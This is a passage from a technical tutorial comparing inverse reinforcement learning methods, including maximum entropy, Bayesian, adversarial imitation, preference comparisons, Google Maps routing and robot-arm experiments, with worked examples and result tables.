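$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial c} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_\tau \exp(-c^\top\mu_\tau/\alpha)\left(-\frac{\mu_\tau}{\alpha}\right) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\mu_\tau$$

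Adding the two gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \frac{\mu_E - \mathbb{E}[\mu_\tau]}{\alpha}$$

which is the demonstrated visitation counts minus the expected ones. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, this gradient reaches zero exactly where the average features match.

On the original toy map with weights $(1, 2)$ and a temperature of 1, routes A, B and C have probabilities of 21%, 21% and 58%. The gradient for the two weights is $(2.58, -1.00)$, the same as for Wang and colleagues' action loss. The gradients match here because the driver makes a single decision and each first action leads to only one route.

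### Soft and hard minimums over several decisions

The action model and the maximum-entropy model no longer agree when one decision follows another. In the redrawn map from the earlier section, A and B share their first move and fork later. At $(1, 2)$, A and B each cost 6, and C costs 5. The action model backs up a hard minimum from the fork, so the shared move has a cost-to-go of 6. The maximum-entropy model backs up a soft minimum, $-\log(e^{-6} + e^{-6})$, so the shared move has a cost-to-go of about 5.31.

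| | Hard minimum | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shared first move | 27% | 42% |
| Probability of route A | 13% | 21% |

The soft model gives A the same probability as on the original map, because only the total cost of each route matters. The hard model's prediction depends on where the fork is. But the soft model gives higher probability to moves that keep many routes open, even pointless ones. If the map had a second route just like B behind the same fork, the soft model would raise the probability of the first move to 52%, while the hard model would leave it at 27%.

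With a weighted-sum cost, the soft version's loss has a linear first term and a convex second term, so it lacks the concave part that can trap training on the action loss. But the soft version has to account for all routes, including those that loop, so its values may not converge if the costs are too low for the temperature, as on the open grid with eight moves per cell. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* proves that, at a temperature of 1, the loss is finite when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of $e^{-c}$ values between non-goal states is below 1, and infinite when it is above 1.

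### A distribution over costs

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns many cost functions instead of one. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the idea as placing a prior over rewards and computing the posterior given the expert's behaviour:

$$P(c \mid D) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_{(x,u)\in D}\pi_c(u\mid x)$$

Suppose the learner considers only the weights $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$, and assigns them equal probability. The first pair gives route A a probability of 21%, and the second gives it 72%. After observing one trip along A, the learner assigns $(1, 4)$ a probability of 77%, and after two trips, 92%. A robot that keeps the whole distribution over weights can detect when plausible costs favor different routes on a new map, and ask for help before choosing.

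The original 2007 version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning models $\pi_c$ as a Boltzmann policy on the optimal cost-to-go, as Wang and colleagues do. Minimising their action loss therefore finds the most probable cost function under a flat prior, and penalising large weights amounts to assuming a different prior. Computing the full posterior usually requires sampling many cost functions and planning with each. Choi and Kim avoided this in 2011 by searching only for the most probable cost function.

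### Learning against a classifier

Osa and colleagues separate reward-learning methods that need a model of the dynamics from those that don't. The feature, margin and Bayesian methods above need one, as does maximum entropy in its original form. Sampling can relax this requirement by replacing the sum over routes with an average over trajectories the learner has tried.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, never plans at all. It trains a classifier $D(x,u)$ to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner instead of the expert, and trains the policy to fool it:

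$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(x,u)] + \mathbb{E}_{E}[\log(1 - D(x,u))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

The last term rewards randomness in the policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this needs only samples from the policy and the expert. The classifier learns by backpropagation, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning with $\log D$ as its cost. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's samples from the expert's and returns one half everywhere, so it's useless as a description of what the expert wanted.

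Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the form of the classifier so that a reward survives. The log-odds that a pair came from the expert are

$$g(x,u) + \gamma h(x') - h(x) - \log\pi(u\mid x)$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The two $h$ terms are potential shaping, the change in rewards that behaviour can't reveal. Giving them a separate function leaves $g$ free to represent the reward, which under the method's assumptions it recovers up to a constant.

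*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a test of this difference in which experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. The GAIL policy failed completely, but an agent retrained on the AIRL reward learned a new crawling gait. However, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reward transfers only to dynamics that leave enough of the same ambiguities open.

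GAIL and AIRL also differ in how they measure the gap between learner and expert. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists the Jensen–Shannon divergence for GAIL and the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence for AIRL. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes the learner heavily for behavior the expert almost never shows, but only mildly for leaving out some of what the expert does.

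### Learning from comparisons

A person who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. In the formulation that *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025), a paper on modelling the decisions of bees, describes, the difference between the two total rewards sets the odds of the preference, and the learner minimises the cross-entropy. In terms of costs, if the person prefers route $\tau_+$ to $\tau_-$,

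$$L = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(c^\top\mu_+ - c^\top\mu_-)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

If a person prefers A to C, the learner at $(1, 2)$ gives that preference a probability of only 27%, and the gradient is $0.73 \times (3, -1)$, or about $(2.19, -0.73)$. This is the same as the maximum-entropy gradient when A and C are the only routes. Because the person supplies the alternative route, training doesn't need a planner to find one.

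The weakness of learning from pairwise comparisons is that someone has to choose informative pairs. Comparing two routes with the same number of grass cells gives no information about how much to penalize grass, whereas a planner inside the training loop finds the learner's current mistakes automatically.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Where the gradient comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
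| Differentiating a planner | Demonstrations, a model, a fast planner | Cost function | Counts along the best routes, or the derivative of the plan |
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrated states and actions | Policy | Backpropagation through the policy alone |
| Feature matching | Demonstrations, features, a planner | Policy, with weights as a by-product | None; it alternates planning and a small optimisation |
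| Maximum entropy | Demonstrations, and a model or many samples | Cost function and a random policy | Demonstrated minus expected counts |
| Bayesian inference | Demonstrations, a model, a prior | Distribution over costs | None when sampling; the action loss when seeking one cost |
| Adversarial imitation | Demonstrations and many trials | Policy, and a reward with AIRL | A classifier, plus reinforcement learning |
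| Comparisons | Pairs of behaviours and a judge | Cost function | Preferred minus rejected counts |

### A test on real routes

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* comes much closer to a fair comparison than the grid experiments of Wang and colleagues, with the same road graph, data and choice of cost functions for every method. It treats them as versions of one game,

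$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\; C_\theta(\pi) - C_\theta(\pi_E)$$

in which one player picks costs that make the expert look cheap beside the learner, and the other picks a policy that closes the gap.

The researchers also built receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), which generalizes the older methods. It uses soft minimums for the first $H$ moves and Dijkstra's algorithm for the rest of the route. With $H = 0$ and a margin in the costs, RHIP is maximum margin planning. With $H = 1$ it is the Bayesian action model, and with unlimited $H$ it is maximum entropy. On the redrawn toy map, the probability of the shared first move is 27% when $H = 1$ and 42% once $H$ reaches the fork.

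The full graph has about 200 million states, each a road segment. The demonstrations were trips that people made with navigation switched on, 110 million for training and 10 million for validation. The average drive was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 segments. Because training on the whole world takes a lot of computation, the researchers compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. The table gives the share of validation trips that the lowest-cost route matched exactly.

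| Cost function | Margin (LEARCH) | Bayesian, hard minimum | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Correction for each edge | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network and corrections | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| The same, for mopeds and scooters | 52.2% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 55.6% |

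For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3% of drives, and a formula with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns matched 42.7%.

Neither the hard nor the soft minimum is consistently better, and they never differ by more than a percentage point. The choice of cost function matters far more, with RHIP gaining about five points when going from a weighted sum to the largest model. The margin method does worst in every row, and with a weighted sum it doesn't beat the hand-tuned formula. The researchers attribute this to its lack of robustness to noise, which is plausible because it compares each trip with a single planned route, and drivers don't all take the same one.

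RHIP's lead over the next-best method is 0.23 points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers. The researchers call these gains statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They argue that the true values are probably lower because all methods used the same validation trips. The reduction in computation is more convincing. With $H = 10$, RHIP trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and also matched the most routes. Unlike methods with a finite $H$, maximum entropy was also unstable, with large spikes in the loss when costs came close to zero, as the eigenvalue condition predicts.

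The Bayesian method planned better routes with the model that had the worse likelihood. Replacing the weighted sum with edge corrections raised the loss from 3.9 to 26.8, but it also raised the share of trips that the planned routes matched from 45.2% to 49.0%.

The final worldwide driving model took 1.4 GPU-years to train and matched 49.6% of trips, against 42.8% for the hand-tuned formula, a relative gain of about 16%. Nearly all of its 360 million parameters are corrections to individual edges. Some of these fix errors in the map rather than capture drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the database marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to cancel the penalty. Such a correction doesn't generalize to other roads.

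The study left out behavioral cloning and adversarial imitation because they would require a routing service to run a learned policy at every step of every request. With learned costs, the service can store one number per edge and find routes with a fast graph search.

### Learning a reward on a physical robot

A robot arm that pushes objects around has no road graph to search, and its engineers may have no good model of how the objects will move. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, learn the model and the reward together while the robot practises. The demonstrations contain only observations such as camera images, with no record of the expert's actions. Their system, MPAIL2, encodes each observation as a list of numbers $z$ and learns to predict how actions change it. A planner samples many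 action sequences, predicts their outcomes and favours those with high total reward. The reward comes from

$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[r(z,z')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{replay}}[r(z,z')] - \beta\,(\text{gradient penalty})$$

where "replay" is the robot's own stored experience and the penalty keeps the reward from changing too sharply. This is again "demonstrated minus own", but the second average comes from what the robot did in the past, so no error passes back through the planner.

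The researchers trained each method three times per task on real robot arms and compared success rates. The cloning baseline was a diffusion policy, a strong recent method, and it did receive the expert's actions.

| Task | MPAIL2, best checkpoint | MPAIL2, last checkpoint | Same without planner, last | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 34% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
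| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 2% | 34% |

Han and colleagues emphasise the best checkpoints, which they picked after testing. At the last checkpoints, which someone would get by stopping at the end of training, MPAIL2 is far ahead on pick and place, level on the mug task and well behind on pushing. Adversarial imitation without a planner or a model never succeeded in the time allowed, and neither did a reinforcement-learning method that received rewards and action labels, so these tasks were hard for methods that need a lot of practice.

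The planner helped most while the reward was still changing. Early in training, it succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the learned policy alone, but once the reward settled, the policy did better. When Han and colleagues let the reward and value losses also train the image encoder, the encodings collapsed in four out of five runs and total successes fell by more than half. This result is relevant to systems that train perception and costs from a single error, as Wang and colleagues do, but Han and colleagues' losses are adversarial, so an ordinary imitation loss may not have this effect.

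The researchers also tested whether learning carries over to pushing or placing in the opposite direction. Starting from the trained networks cut the time to the best pushing checkpoint from 50 minutes to 20. But at the last checkpoint, the transferred system succeeded in 64% of pushing trials, compared with 80% for one trained from scratch.

### Scoring explanations with a planner

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, keep the planner but give up gradients. Their robot has to work out a task such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, proposes short programs that state goals, their order and any constraints. A planner then scores each program $E$ by how sensible the demonstration would have been if $E$ were the aim:

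$$P(E\mid D)\;\propto\;P(E)\prod_k P(\tau_k\mid x_k, E)$$

where $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th demonstration and $x_k$ its starting scene. The vision-language model sees the scores and proposes better programs.

To compute a score, the planner also generates strategies that the person could have used but didn't. A driver who passes through a village on the only road reveals nothing about the village, but one who leaves a faster road to go there probably had a reason. For each strategy, the planner samples many motions and takes a soft minimum of their costs, so a strategy with many low-cost executions ranks above one that works only by luck. The score also favours programs that explain apparent coincidences. If only one in a hundred low-cost motions would keep a mug upright by chance, a demonstration that keeps it upright is about a hundred times more likely under a program that requires it.

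On 25 simulated tasks about where and in what order to move objects, the inferred programs succeeded on new layouts in 59% of trials after three demonstrations, compared with 22% without the planner's score. Success rates were lower on ten tasks that also involved counting or conditions, at 24% with the score and 14% without it. In tests with a real arm, the method found the right program for three of four longer tasks. After three demonstrations, its plans met the person's aim in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the score. These figures come from reconstructions of real scenes, and dropped objects and missed grasps lowered the success rate on the physical arm. The baselines were versions of the same system with parts removed, so the tests don't compare it with other ways of learning rewards.

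A program can state directly that one thing must happen before another. But the method doesn't learn numerical trade-offs, such as how much worse gravel is than tarmac, and a gradient is most useful for learning those.

### Choosing between them

Few methods improve on differentiating the planner when the model is known and the planner is fast. One search finds both the learner's mistake and the counts needed to correct it, and the learned costs work with any other planner for the same graph. The Google Maps results suggest that such a learner loses little accuracy by using hard minimums, provided it still models the driver's choices as random instead of using a margin. When routes vary a great deal and the graph is small enough, maximum entropy is an alternative with a convex loss, though it takes more computation.

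If nobody can write down the dynamics, the learner has to gather samples, and the best method depends on how many trials the robot can run. GAIL and AIRL suit tasks with a good simulator, where trials are easy and safe to run. For a real arm, the results of Han and colleagues suggest learning a model and planning with it. When the setting won't change and demonstrations are plentiful, behavioural cloning may be enough, as it was for pushing a block.

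Comparisons are the natural choice when people can judge behaviour but not produce it. This is common with language models, where a reader may recognise the better of two answers without being able to write either. The usual reward model is trained with the comparison loss above, replacing the two routes with two answers to the same prompt and the negative cost with a network's score. When people write answers as demonstrations, the language model usually learns from them by cloning.

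*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes access to the dynamics as essential because it lets a learner match whole distributions of behaviour, which reduces compounding errors. For a language model the dynamics are trivial, since each step adds a token (a word or part of one) to the text. Planning is hard because there are so many options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ ways to write the next five, so an exhaustive search for the best answer is infeasible and training uses sampled answers instead. Neither the comparison loss nor the cloning loss passes an error through a planner.
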